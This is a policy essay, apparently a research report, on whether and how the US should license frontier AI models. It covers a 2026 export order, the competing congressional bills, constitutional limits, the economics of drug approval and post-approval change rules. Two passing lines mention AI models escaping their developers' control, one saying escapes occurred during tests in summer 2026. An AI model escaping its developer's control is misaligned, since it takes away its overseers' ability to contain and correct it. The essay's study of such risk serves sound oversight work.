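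A frontier model may be out of date within a year, so its developer couldn't wait as long as Vanda did. An AI regulator would need deadlines measured in weeks, and a court would need to hear appeals almost as quickly. Congress could require a decision within 45 days without favoring the developer, by keeping the model off the market if the regulator is late.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

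The US government has already forced two frontier models off the market without a law requiring models to be approved. On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter that placed export restrictions on its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to the Cato Institute (2026). Anthropic would need US approval before foreign nationals could use them. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this an unprecedented use of export control laws, which govern transfers of sensitive technology, to restrict the mere use of a model.

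Anthropic shut off access for everyone. Out of Control's *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* describes this as seemingly the only way to comply, and suggests the government may have intended it. A developer cannot quickly check every user's citizenship, and many foreign nationals live in the United States. The suspension proved temporary.

The letter came ten days after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, whose testing section barred agencies from treating it as authority for mandatory licensing. Hyperdimensional's *leviathan waking* argues that this text gave Anthropic good reason to think it could release Fable without explicit permission. But the order didn't rule out using other laws.

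In practice Anthropic bore the burden of proof, because the restriction stayed in place unless the government granted permission, even though its models had not failed any published standard. Anthropic also had fewer ways to appeal than a drug company, because export law exempts most Commerce Department decisions from the usual court review of agency action. It could still have argued that the order was unconstitutional.

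Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer, who had opposed an FDA for algorithms, also objected to this. They warned that unexplained export orders would make companies "slow-walk new models", according to the R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of 'ad hoc' AI regulation*. An approval law could at least have required the government to publish its standard and explain its decision. But the episode also shows how quickly the government can act without those requirements. A regulator would need some similar emergency power for a model found to be dangerous after release.

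In July, Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) reported that AI companies needed to keep the government happy after what had happened to Fable. The White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's decision to release a model that month.

### How the 2026 proposals would stop a model

OpenAI published its own plan in June, under which Congress would require the most capable models to be evaluated by CAISI before public release, once the institute had enough staff and expertise. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a study for the Institute for Security and Technology, reviews each of the plan's provisions. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not approve or block a release. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed the legal deadline because it lacked people or computers, the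 developer could release the model without penalty.

Khan points out that this system would be weakest when CAISI was busiest, and that automatic permission "inverts the usual precautionary logic". Kelsey worked under a similar default, but the FDA could refuse a drug. Under OpenAI's plan, the developer could release its model even if CAISI objected strongly or never finished its tests, so nobody would have to prove anything. Khan suggests giving a late evaluator a limited extension. That would help with a short backlog, but Congress would still have to decide what happens when the extension ends.

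Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar negotiated a bill that would let the government block certain advanced models it judged unsafe. They had published no text by mid-September, when *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported terms that aides and a lobbyist had described to Reuters. Developers would have a duty to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and a company could challenge a block in federal court. Companies would also have to show that they were taking reasonable precautions, and the commerce secretary could request proof, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

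Under these terms, the developer would have to justify its precautions if the secretary asked, but it apparently wouldn't need permission to release a model, so it could go ahead if the government said nothing. If the government blocked a release, the developer would have to sue. The outcome would then depend on how far the court deferred to the government's judgment, which the reported terms left open.

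Anthropic objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to stop models, and disagreements with the company held up the Senate bill in July. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close* attributes this to Punchbowl, which covers Congress. Yet in June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued that governments should have legal authority "to block or deter dangerous deployments". Khan describes that plan as an FAA-style regime in which the government could stop or reverse the release of models that failed their tests.

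The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, which Politico published on October 16, would give the government a much narrower power to block a model. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court to block the model, and that no other agency could suspend one.

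Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or outside evaluators. It would have to consider the harm a block would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, notes that the draft doesn't require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

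Under this bill, the government would bear the whole burden of proof, and a developer could release its model unless a judge stopped it. American merger law is similar. Companies planning a large merger notify the government, usually wait 30 days, and may then go ahead unless the government persuades a court to stop them.

The requirement of imminent harm could be especially hard to meet. A model might help a group start work on a biological weapon that would take a year to finish. Kelsey could not have met that requirement in early 1961, when she had reports of nerve damage but no data on pregnancy.

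An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill represented the proposals in the company's June framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). After the criticism, Anthropic promised to rewrite the language that overrides state laws. Hashim praises the draft's provisions on company security and containment failures, but sees it as a company's attempt to protect itself after the executive branch targeted it. The fear of being targeted is reasonable, because officials could use a power to block models against a company they disliked. Requiring written reasons for a refusal and allowing a fast appeal would protect developers from this without making a dangerous model nearly impossible to stop.

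### After the November elections

None of these proposals had become law by early December. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that the Senate talks had stalled by September 29, when Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the election. Democrats then won both houses, and bills that haven't passed when the current Congress ends in January will expire.

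Cruz will lose the chair of the Commerce Committee. His likely successor, Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, released principles in October that included a federal testing role (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). Democrats plan to introduce many AI bills when they take control of Congress, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026).

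One of those bills will probably be a new version of the FRONTIER Act. Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, says it would let the government order specific corrections or pause a model when a developer failed to adequately reduce a catastrophic risk. The original bill allowed a suspension only when the danger was imminent. Ordering corrections would also give the government an option short of a ban. The government would still have to act first, whereas Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make the developer wait for approval.

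The day after the election, Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, predicted that Congress would pass a bill in early 2027 requiring testing and approval of the most powerful models. Democrats may hold 56 Senate seats, so they would need four Republican votes to reach the 60 that most bills require. Trump would also have to sign the bill, unless two-thirds of each house voted to override a veto. McQue (2026), in *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats*, expects stiff opposition from the administration. Hashim thinks the scale of the defeat may change Trump's mind, so the prediction depends on how Trump reacts.

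### Free speech

Requiring approval for AI models raises a constitutional problem that requiring it for drugs mostly doesn't. Models produce text, and American courts are deeply hostile to "prior restraint", meaning rules that require government permission to publish. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute called an earlier licensing proposal an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint", in a comment quoted in thezvi's *RTFB*. *Out of Control* quotes a similar objection to the June export order.

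The closest precedent also involved export controls. In the 1990s the government required a license to put encryption software on the internet. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued, and in 1999 a federal appeals court held that the license requirement was an unconstitutional prior restraint on his source code. The court later withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government loosened the rules before they did. The opinion is not binding precedent, but in 2000 another appeals court also held that the First Amendment protects source code.

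Model weights have a weaker claim than source code to protection as speech. Programmers read source code and use it to explain ideas to one another, which mattered to the judges in 1999, but nobody can read billions of weights that way. Courts have also let the government regulate what software does. In 2001 an appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that broke the copy protection on DVDs, because the order targeted the program's function. A rule about whether a model can break into a bank's network would be similar, but a rule against politically offensive answers, like the ones in China's standard, would regulate the content of the answers and would probably fail in an American court.

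If courts treated a model as protected speech, Congress could not simply copy the FDA. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a film censor must bear the burden of proof. The censor must also either license the film or go to court within a short, fixed time, and the court must decide promptly. The FDA puts the burden of proof on the applicant and can keep a drug off the market by doing nothing. Anthropic's draft comes much closer to the *Freedman* rules, which is probably the best argument for it.

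A narrow law aimed at dangerous capabilities would have a good chance of surviving a free-speech challenge, though the Supreme Court has not ruled on whether model weights are speech. The challenge is likely to be strongest from developers that release their weights to the public, since this looks most like publication. A regulator would also most want to review these releases in advance, because nobody can recall them.

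### Due process and delegated power

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking someone's property or liberty without due process, which normally means telling them the reasons and letting them respond. National security does not remove this duty entirely. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese citizens, to sell its wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. An appeals court ruled in 2014 that the government should have shown Ralls the unclassified evidence and given it a chance to answer.

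That ruling matters for AI because some of the government's tests are classified. A regulator could probably withhold the details of a classified hacking test, but it would have a weak legal case if it refused a model without giving any reason. Courts also tend to protect what a company already has more strongly than what it is only applying for. So Anthropic would have had a better due process claim in June, when it lost the use of models it had already released, than a developer still waiting for a first approval.

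Congress can't hand its lawmaking power to an agency without giving it an "intelligible principle" to follow. This test is easy to meet in practice. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes for failing it only in 1935, and in June 2025 it rejected a challenge to a fund that subsidizes telephone and internet service. Reactor regulators have worked for decades under a standard of "adequate protection", which Congress never defined. A law that required an AI regulator to refuse models posing an unreasonable risk of catastrophe would probably be specific enough.

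An agency would have more trouble creating an approval regime from existing law. Since 2022 the Supreme Court has required clear authorization from Congress before an agency claims a new power of vast economic or political significance. In 2024 it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. CAISSI could not turn NIST's work on measurement into a power to license models without legal risk, and the use of export law against Fable 5 could be challenged on similar grounds.

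Congress would also have to leave the final decision with a public official. In the 2025 case, the Court allowed a private company to help run the telephone fund because the Federal Communications Commission kept control. Private evaluators could therefore test a model and recommend that the government refuse it, but a law that let them refuse it themselves would be much harder to defend.

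## What wrong approvals, wrong refusals and delay cost

A regulator with the power to refuse products can make two kinds of mistake. It can approve a product that turns out to be harmful or useless (a Type I error), or refuse or delay one that would have helped people (a Type II error). If the evidence stays the same, a stricter standard reduces wrong approvals but increases wrong refusals. Better evidence can reduce both, but it takes time to gather, and people go without the product in the meantime. Economists have argued about this balance since the 1970s, mostly over drugs, and opponents of an "FDA for AI" rely heavily on their work.

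### Why regulators fear wrong approvals more

In September 2004 Merck withdrew its arthritis painkiller Vioxx after a trial found that the drug doubled the rate of heart attacks and strokes. Carpenter and Ting (2007), in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, cite an FDA epidemiologist's estimate that Vioxx had caused 27,000 to 55,000 deaths in about five years. Their example of the opposite mistake is the beta blockers, heart drugs that the United States was slow to approve. The pharmacologist William Wardell estimated that the delay in approving one of them, alprenolol, caused more than 10,000 American deaths a year. That would make the delay about as deadly as Vioxx, but Carpenter and Ting point out that Wardell had no rigorous statistical method and that they know of nobody who has replicated his figure.

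Politicians respond to the victims they can see. A patient who has a heart attack while taking an approved drug can be identified and may sue, but one who dies for want of an unapproved drug usually never learns that it existed. *A Deadly Caution* (2015), a commentary from the free-market foundation FEE, says such patients end up in an "invisible graveyard". Seidman's *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977) reports that Alexander Schmidt, the FDA's commissioner in the 1970s, could not find a single congressional hearing in the agency's history about its failure to approve a drug. Hearings that criticized approvals were so frequent that his staff had not tried to count them.

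One cautious official can do a lot of harm in such a system. FDA staff told Seidman about a colleague who could block heart drugs, distrusted the drug companies and thought there were already enough drugs on the market. The agency approved no new cardiovascular drugs between 1968 and 1972.

Regulators also face pressure to approve. Merrell pushed Frances Kelsey of the FDA hard to approve thalidomide, and in 1988 more than 1,000 AIDS patients and activists protested outside the FDA to demand experimental treatments. An AI regulator would probably feel this pressure more than the FDA does. The developer and customers waiting for the model would complain at once about a two-month delay, even though nobody could name the discoveries lost to it.

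### Peltzman's study of the 1962 drug law

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure what consumers had gained or lost from the 1962 law that made companies prove their drugs worked. Supporters of the law believed that companies' exaggerated claims had led doctors to waste money on useless drugs. If so, Peltzman reasoned, demand for a new drug would have fallen once doctors found out that it didn't work. He used prices and market shares to estimate the demand for new drugs shortly after launch and four years later. The estimates were close, so he concluded that there had been little waste for the law to prevent.

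Initial demand for new drugs was lower after 1962. Peltzman blamed the 1962 law's limits on what companies could claim, and counted the drop as a loss of useful information. Companies also introduced fewer drugs with new active ingredients, about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970, compared with about 42 a year from 1951 to 1962. This meant less competition for older drugs, and so higher prices.

Peltzman estimated that the law saved consumers about $100 million a year on ineffective drugs. He also estimated that it cost them $300 million to $400 million a year in lost drugs and information, and about $50 million a year through weaker competition. By these estimates, the law left consumers $250 million to $350 million a year worse off.

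The weak point is Peltzman's test for waste, which works only if doctors learn from experience which drugs are useless. Seidman doubts that they learn much without large controlled experiments. Many patients get better anyway, so a useless drug can keep its reputation and its sales for decades. The FDA's review of drugs it had cleared before 1962 supports this doubt. By 1984 the agency had judged about 1,050 of some 3,400 products ineffective. That is hard to reconcile with Peltzman's finding of little waste, though some of the ineffective products may have sold too poorly to waste much money.

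FDA officials attacked the study on other grounds at Senate hearings in 1973. They said the decline in new drugs had begun before 1962, which Peltzman had tried to allow for. They also said he should have counted only important drugs, whose number had been steady for 22 years. Peltzman later replied that the FDA's idea of importance was subjective, and that an unpublished version of its list showed a significant change.

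Senator Gaylord Nelson demanded that Peltzman name one significant drug that Americans were missing. Peltzman was not a pharmacologist, and his argument depended as much on drugs that nobody had developed as on existing ones. He mentioned practolol and oxprenolol, two beta blockers on sale in Britain. Practolol's maker later withdrew the tablets, in the mid-1970s, because they had damaged patients' eyes and, in some cases, the lining of the abdomen.

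Peltzman's estimate for safety was even more speculative, because it compared the harm from an occasional disaster like thalidomide with the harm from delaying major advances, and nobody knew how often either would happen. He thought the law had made little difference to safety so far, and that Americans would probably gain by accepting more risk to get new drugs sooner.

Wardell's evidence persuaded the FDA, although Peltzman's had not. He compared the drugs introduced in Britain and the United States from 1962 to 1971 and found that Britain had got more drugs, or got them sooner, without suffering much more harm. He wanted to keep drug regulation but rely more on monitoring after release. By 1974 the FDA had removed some of its bottlenecks, and the head of its drug bureau had withdrawn the agency's earlier claim that Americans were missing nothing.

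In *Peltzman Revisited*, the economist Casey Mulligan studies what happened after the United States made it easier to get generic drugs approved in 2017. More manufacturers entered the market and prices fell. Mulligan calculates that consumers gained more from this competition than they lost through weaker incentives to invent new drugs. He also finds unprecedented net benefits from the accelerated approval of Covid vaccines in 2020. The vaccine makers still tested their products on tens of thousands of volunteers, so the vaccine result is better evidence against delay than against mandatory testing.

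### How strict a drug trial should be

The FDA's usual standard gives a useless drug a 2.5 percent chance of passing a trial. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, ask whether one standard makes sense for every disease. They give each mistake a cost in health rather than money, and look for the trial that makes the expected total as small as possible. An earlier version, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, sets out the calculation:

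Expected cost = p₀ × c₁ × (N × α + n) + p₁ × c₂ × N × (β + γ × n)

Here p₀ is the chance that the drug is useless and p₁ the chance that it works. N is the number of people with the disease, and n is the number of patients in each half of the trial. A useless drug passes with probability α, and an effective one fails with probability β. A patient suffers harm c₁ from the side effects of a useless drug, or c₂ from going without an effective one. The last term, γ × n, accounts for the delay to everyone with the disease, which grows with the size of the trial.

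Montazerhodjat and Lo measure harm on a scale from 0 for full health to 1 for death. They set the harm of approving a useless drug (c₁) at 0.07 for all drugs, based on American data on the harm done by medical treatment. They base the harm of missing an effective drug (c₂) on the deaths and disability that each disease causes, which gives 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer. Missing an effective drug for pancreatic cancer is therefore about ten times as bad, per patient, as approving a useless one, while for prostate cancer it is slightly less bad.

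In the final version, the best standard for pancreatic cancer lets a useless drug pass 23.9 to 27.8 percent of the time, roughly ten times as often as the FDA's standard of 2.5 percent. For prostate cancer, the best standard allows 1.2 to 1.5 percent, which is stricter than the FDA's. The 2015 version covers 25 deadly diseases and finds the FDA's standard too strict for 20 of them and too loose for five, including diabetes and breast cancer.

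These results depend on the assumption that half of the drugs in trials work. In that case, about a fifth of the pancreatic cancer drugs approved under a 28 percent standard would be useless. If only one drug in ten worked, about 70 percent of the drugs approved under that standard would be useless, and the best standard would be stricter. A laxer standard could itself lower the share of drugs that work, since companies would have more reason to test drugs that are unlikely to work. Isakov and colleagues leave this effect out because they treat the set of drugs in trials as fixed.

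### How a veto changes what companies test and submit

Carpenter and Ting studied that effect with a mathematical model in which a company knows more than the regulator about how good its product is. At each stage, the company can pay for another public experiment, pay to submit the product, or give up. Both want good products on the market, but the regulator has a higher standard.

Companies with the best private information and early results submit first. Others keep testing, hoping for a better record, and those with the worst prospects drop out before the regulator sees anything. So a regulator that seldom refuses a product may still keep many bad ones off the market. It has much more trouble screening out products just below its standard, because their makers behave like the makers of slightly better ones.

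The model also predicts that making submission more expensive can lead to more wrong approvals, because a company that pays a lot to apply seems confident and the regulator is readier to believe it. Carpenter and Ting looked for signs of this in FDA records. When approval times fell, the share of approved drugs that later proved doubtful seemed to fall too, though the result was statistically significant on only one of their two measures. Better methods of detecting hazards may have arrived in the same years, but the result is still some evidence that slower reviews are not necessarily safer.

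*Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) studies how long a company will keep paying for tests. The company profits from approval whether or not the product is good. The evaluator, who decides on approval, gains from approving a good product and loses from approving a bad one, but does not pay for the research.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bad product does as much harm as a good one does good. If the evaluator must give one final answer, it will accept any product that is at least 50 percent likely to be good. A company with a doubtful product will stop testing as soon as the evidence reaches 50 percent, so half of the products approved this way will be bad. If the evaluator can instead keep asking for more evidence, and holds out for 90 percent, fewer bad products will be approved. But companies will give up sooner on products that look unpromising, some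 of which would have been good.

Henry and Ottaviani find that the evaluator does better if it announces a somewhat lower standard in advance, say 80 percent, and keeps to it. Companies then have a reason to continue their research, and they gain too. This is a good argument for an AI regulator to publish its standard early and not add requirements during a review.

They also find that when research is expensive enough, or delay costly enough, society does better if the company decides when to stop testing. This result would not support releasing AI models freely, though opponents of AI licensing could cite it. Even when the company makes that decision, someone who would suffer from a bad product can look at the evidence and turn it down, as a doctor can on a patient's behalf. A hospital that loses its computers to an AI-assisted attack had no chance to turn the model down.

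### What NuScale spent on its reactor

Producing evidence for a regulator can be expensive. NuScale, the company whose small reactor had the boron problem, says it spent more than $500 million and 2 million hours of labor preparing its design application, according to World Nuclear News' *NuScale SMR receives US design certification approval*. Taxpayers paid a large share of the company's costs. The Department of Energy's *NRC Approves NuScale Power's Uprated Small Modular Reactor Design* (2025) puts federal support for NuScale's design and licensing work at more than $575 million.

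Only a small part of such spending goes to the regulator. Six design reviews took an average of 179,395 staff hours each, according to NRC's *New Reactors Business Line Fee Estimates* (2025), or about $57 million at the agency's 2024 rate of $317 an hour. The largest part pays for the designer's own development and testing, according to NRC's *Counting the Costs on Advanced Reactor Reviews* (2015). A company would have to do much of that work even without a regulator, since few customers would buy an untested reactor. Regulation therefore accounts for only part of NuScale's half a billion dollars, and nobody has worked out how much.

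The NRC received NuScale's application in January 2017 and finished its safety report in August 2020, according to the NRC's *Application Review Schedule for the NuScale US600 Design*. It issued the final certification in January 2023, six years after NuScale applied. By then NuScale had asked the NRC to approve a more powerful version, McDermott (2023) reports. Nobody has built the certified version.

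NuScale and the NRC both wasted time during the review of NuScale's reactor design. NRC's *Lessons Learned from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff's Review* (2022) describes how NuScale applied before it had finished designing the pipes or testing an important valve in the emergency cooling system. The tests then forced it to change the design in the middle of the review. The NRC gave the company no estimate of what the review would cost, and its staff sometimes spent more effort on a part of the design than the risk justified. The industry's trade group wanted future reviews to take less than two years and cost less than $10 million. The NRC finished the technical review of NuScale's later, more powerful design in under two years, according to Utility Dive.

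An AI developer could avoid NuScale's mistake by finishing its model and tests before submitting them, but that is difficult when developers keep changing a model until shortly before release.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Whether reviewing AI models is worth the cost depends on a few quantities that can be written down, even though nobody knows their values. Let p be the chance that a new model is dangerous enough to cause a disaster, d the chance that the review detects the danger and stops the release, and H the harm this prevents. Review pays if

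p × d × H > cost of delay + cost of wrong refusals

All the numbers that follow are invented. Suppose that 1 percent of frontier models are dangerous, that the review catches half of them, and that each dangerous model would do $200 billion of harm. The expected gain from reviewing one model is 0.01 × 0.5 × $200 billion, or $1 billion.

Suppose also that the review takes two months and that each month without the model costs society $0.4 billion, so the delay costs $0.8 billion. If the regulator wrongly refuses 2 percent of safe models, and each refusal loses a year of benefits, wrong refusals add about $0.1 billion per model reviewed. The total cost is $0.9 billion, slightly less than the benefit of the review.

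If the tests catch only 20 percent of dangerous models, the gain falls to $0.4 billion, which is less than the review costs. A two-month review breaks even if the tests catch 45 percent. A three-week review costs much less and is clearly worthwhile with good tests.

| Dangerous models caught | Length of review | Expected gain | Expected cost | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Two months | $1.0 billion | $0.9 billion | Gain of $0.1 billion |
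| 20% | Two months | $0.4 billion | $0.9 billion | Loss of $0.5 billion |
| 50% | Three weeks | $1.0 billion | $0.4 billion | Gain of $0.6 billion |
| 20% | Three weeks | $0.4 billion | $0.4 billion | About even |

Better testing looks like a good investment in the table, but a shorter review may also catch less. The harm is even less certain than the detection rate. None of these reviews would be worth the cost if p were 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, but all of them would be if H were $2 trillion, which is plausible for a severe pandemic.

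Two corrections would lower the gain. The review should get credit only for dangers the developer would not have caught and dealt with itself. And a refusal may only postpone the harm if another company is about to release an equally dangerous model beyond the regulator's reach.

A delay can also be useful. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) propose that developers voluntarily let the Commerce Department's AI institute test powerful new models for two or three weeks before general release. If the institute found a serious hacking ability, the government's cybersecurity agency could help hospitals, local governments and others strengthen their defenses. This would reduce harm even if nobody ever refused a model. Ball and Frazier admit that the biggest uncertainty is whether developers would agree, though they expect companies to prefer voluntary testing to a mandatory system,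 or to being blamed for an attack that testing might have prevented.

### The case against an "FDA for AI" and the replies

In 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said the Trump administration was considering a rule requiring advanced AI models to be "proven safe" before release, as drugs are. The White House soon played this down. Neil Chilson, who had argued against AI licensing with Adam Thierer in 2023, answered Hassett in *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* (2026).

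Chilson's most distinctive argument is that a drug typically takes 10 to 15 years to get from discovery to approval, while an AI model often lasts only 10 to 15 months before a better one replaces it. The comparison exaggerates the problem, because most of those years go to research and trials rather than to the FDA's review. Warner's bill would give the government 45 days with a model. A two-month review also wouldn't necessarily take two months off each model's commercial life, because its replacement would arrive two months late too. During the delay, users would lose the difference in value between the new model and the one they already had. That could still be a lot of money, especially if progress is fast, but it is far less than the whole value of AI.

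Chilson also argues that a drug has a specific use, whereas a general model has countless uses, most of them safe. A regulator that held back a model because it was good at hacking would also hold back its use in reading medical scans, detecting fraud and discovering drugs. In the 1970s, critics of the FDA similarly objected to its all-or-nothing decisions about drugs that helped some patients and hurt others. Conditional approval would ease this problem, but it would do little about a model that anyone can download and alter.

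Approval may protect the leading companies from competition, because they can afford lawyers and delays that start-ups often cannot. Neel Guha and colleagues, whom Carpenter and Ezell list among the critics of licensing, raised this concern in 2023. The usual reply is to keep the scope narrow. *Certified Safe* would cover only the largest training runs, and it projected that the biggest of these would cost $1 billion by 2027. A review as expensive as the NRC's average of $57 million would add about 6 percent to that. The same fee would ruin a university laboratory, so the computing threshold would have to rise as computing gets cheaper to keep such laboratories exempt. But if it rose too quickly, dangerous models would escape review.

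Opponents also fear that foreign developers would overtake American ones. Congress could require approval of foreign models sold in the United States, so that all sellers in that market would face the same requirement. It could not stop people elsewhere from using unapproved models, or Americans from downloading them. If American developers were six months ahead, a two-month delay would use up a third of their lead. However, a lead helps little if a rival can steal the model. The protections against theft in *Certified Safe* might preserve more of the lead than the review would use up.

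Chilson wants the government to support voluntary testing and respond quickly to concrete threats. That leaves the developer in control of what outsiders learn about its model, and companies may disclose less when rules are loose. Seidman reports that in the 1970s drug companies made bolder claims and disclosed fewer hazards in Latin America, where the rules were looser, than in the United States. *Certified Safe* lists this gap in knowledge between companies and everyone else among the main reasons for requiring approval.

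The most serious reply is that some harms from AI could not be undone. A government can end a delay whenever it likes, but it can't recall a model that thousands of people have copied, or stop an epidemic by withdrawing the software that helped start it. Chilson could rightly answer that the patients who died waiting for beta blockers can't be brought back either, so irreversibility alone does not settle the argument.

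The size of the worst case is a stronger reason for caution. The FDA can make a mistake with one drug, learn from it and do better with the next, as it did after thalidomide. A society might not get that chance after an AI disaster that killed millions of people. The worked example treats a 1 percent chance of losing $200 billion as no worse than a certain loss of $2 billion, but people buy insurance because they don't see risks that way. Carpenter and Ting allow for this by setting the regulator's standard above the company's, and suggest that the gap can represent what a nervous public would demand for accepting the risk of a disaster. How large that gap should be for AI is a political choice that better estimates of p and d would not settle.

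## Changes and failures after approval

Products change after regulators approve them. Aircraft makers stretch the fuselage, reactor operators replace worn parts, and software companies retrain their models. Requiring a full review of every change would lead companies to put off repairs and improvements, but requiring no reviews would let a company win approval for one product and end up selling another. Regulators must also handle approved products that turn out to be dangerous. Both problems are harder with AI, because developers change their models often and can't recall the ones they have published.

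### Old aircraft designs and new rules

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Changes to Type Certificates*, a design change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on the aircraft's weight, balance, strength, reliability or anything else that matters to its airworthiness. Every other change is major, apart from some special categories such as noise. For a major change, the company must show the FAA that the changed parts and the areas they affect meet the rules.

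By 2000, manufacturers were designing fewer new aircraft and repeatedly changing old ones, so a new airplane could only have to meet the standards of an earlier decade. The FAA (2000) responded with the changed product rule, which by default applies the standards in force when the company applies for the change. The company can still use older standards if the FAA finds that the change is not significant, if the change doesn't affect the area in question, or if the newer standard would add little safety or be impractical. These exceptions let the 737 MAX, approved as a change to a 1967 design, keep an older style of cockpit warning system.

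A change automatically counts as significant if it alters the aircraft's general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold. The FAA considers each change together with earlier ones, which makes it harder to avoid newer rules by splitting a big change into small ones. Under *Changes requiring a new type certificate* in the Code of Federal Regulations, the company needs a new certificate if the FAA would have to investigate almost the whole design again.

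The test about assumptions would suit AI well. Suppose a regulator approved a model assuming that a person would read every program it wrote before running it. If the developer later let the model run its own programs, the approval would rest on a false assumption, even though the weights were the same. The exception for impractical upgrades is harder to justify in AI. Redesigning a cockpit is expensive and requires pilots to retrain, but a developer can usually run this year's tests on last year's model in a few days.

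### Eight questions for reactor operators

A reactor operator decides for itself whether a change needs the NRC's permission, using a rule known as 10 CFR 50.59. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Changes, tests, and experiments* sets out eight effects, and a change that would have any of them needs a license amendment first. In plain terms, the operator must ask whether the change would:

1. make an accident covered by the safety analysis more than minimally more frequent;
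2. do the same for a malfunction of important safety equipment;
3. make the consequences of such an accident more than minimally worse;
4. do the same for the consequences of such a malfunction;
5. make a new type of accident possible;
6. make possible a malfunction with a new result;
7. exceed or alter a design limit for the barriers that hold in radioactive material;
8. depart from the methods of calculation used in the safety analysis.

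A change to the license's technical specifications, which include the plant's operating limits, also needs an amendment. For each change made without NRC permission, the operator must record why it passes the screening, and it must send the NRC a summary at least every 24 months. The rule covers unusual tests and experiments as well as permanent changes. An AI regulator's rule should also cover tests, since the escapes of summer 2026 happened during tests.

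An operator that decides for itself whether a change needs approval may decide wrongly. Around 2010 Southern California Edison replaced the steam generators at its San Onofre plant with ones of a modified design, and concluded that most of the project did not need the NRC's prior approval. In January 2012 a tube in one of the new generators leaked. Inspectors found unexpected wear in more than 3,000 tubes across the two reactors, and neither reactor ran again. The manufacturer's computer model had badly underestimated how fast steam would flow past the tubes.

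That history makes part of a recent proposal look risky. NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* would let operators change some calculation methods without the agency's review if they adopted an acceptable program for checking their models. Operators could also use numerical risk estimates to show that a change added no more than a minimal risk. The AI equivalent would be to let a developer replace the test for a dangerous ability and then use the new test to clear its own update. An AI regulator should keep control of the tests even if it lets developers clear many of their own changes.

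### Updates that the FDA approves in advance

A significant change to a medical device normally needs a new application. That is awkward for AI software, which companies improve by retraining it on new data. Since 2022, Congress has let the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device, in which the company describes the updates it expects to make. The company can then make those updates without applying again. The FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024, and the current version is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2025). Companies can use the plans on all three of the main routes to market (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

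A plan has three parts. The description of modifications lists the specific updates. The modification protocol says how the company will collect data, retrain the software, test it and send it to users, and sets the results an update must achieve. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each update, alone and combined with the others. The FDA's 2024 guidance recommends a limited number of specific changes and generally keeps the device to its approved uses. If an update fails its tests for a reason the company can't resolve, the company must record the failure and leave the update out. Selling a device that departs from the plan is generally illegal, and the FDA can seize the product or go to court.

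One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is an intensive-care alarm that detects when a patient becomes unstable. The maker's plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, provided the alarm still catches about as many real emergencies. After retraining, the maker notices that the software can now predict instability before it begins. The maker must submit a new application to the FDA before advertising this, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions.

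Frontier models also gain abilities that nobody planned, but the FDA's trigger for a new review would work badly for them. The alarm's maker has to apply because it wants to make a new claim. An AI developer doesn't want to advertise that its model has become better at designing pathogens, and users could exploit that ability even if the developer never mentioned it. For AI, discovering the ability should be enough to reopen the review.

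Few companies have used the plans so far. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that 28 of the 168 AI devices authorized in 2024 (16.7 percent) had one, and more than half of those were in radiology.

The same study found that the makers came from nine countries. The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk AI systems, requiring a new assessment after a substantial modification unless the provider defined the change in advance. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the law doesn't specify how detailed the definition must be.

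### One update, step by step

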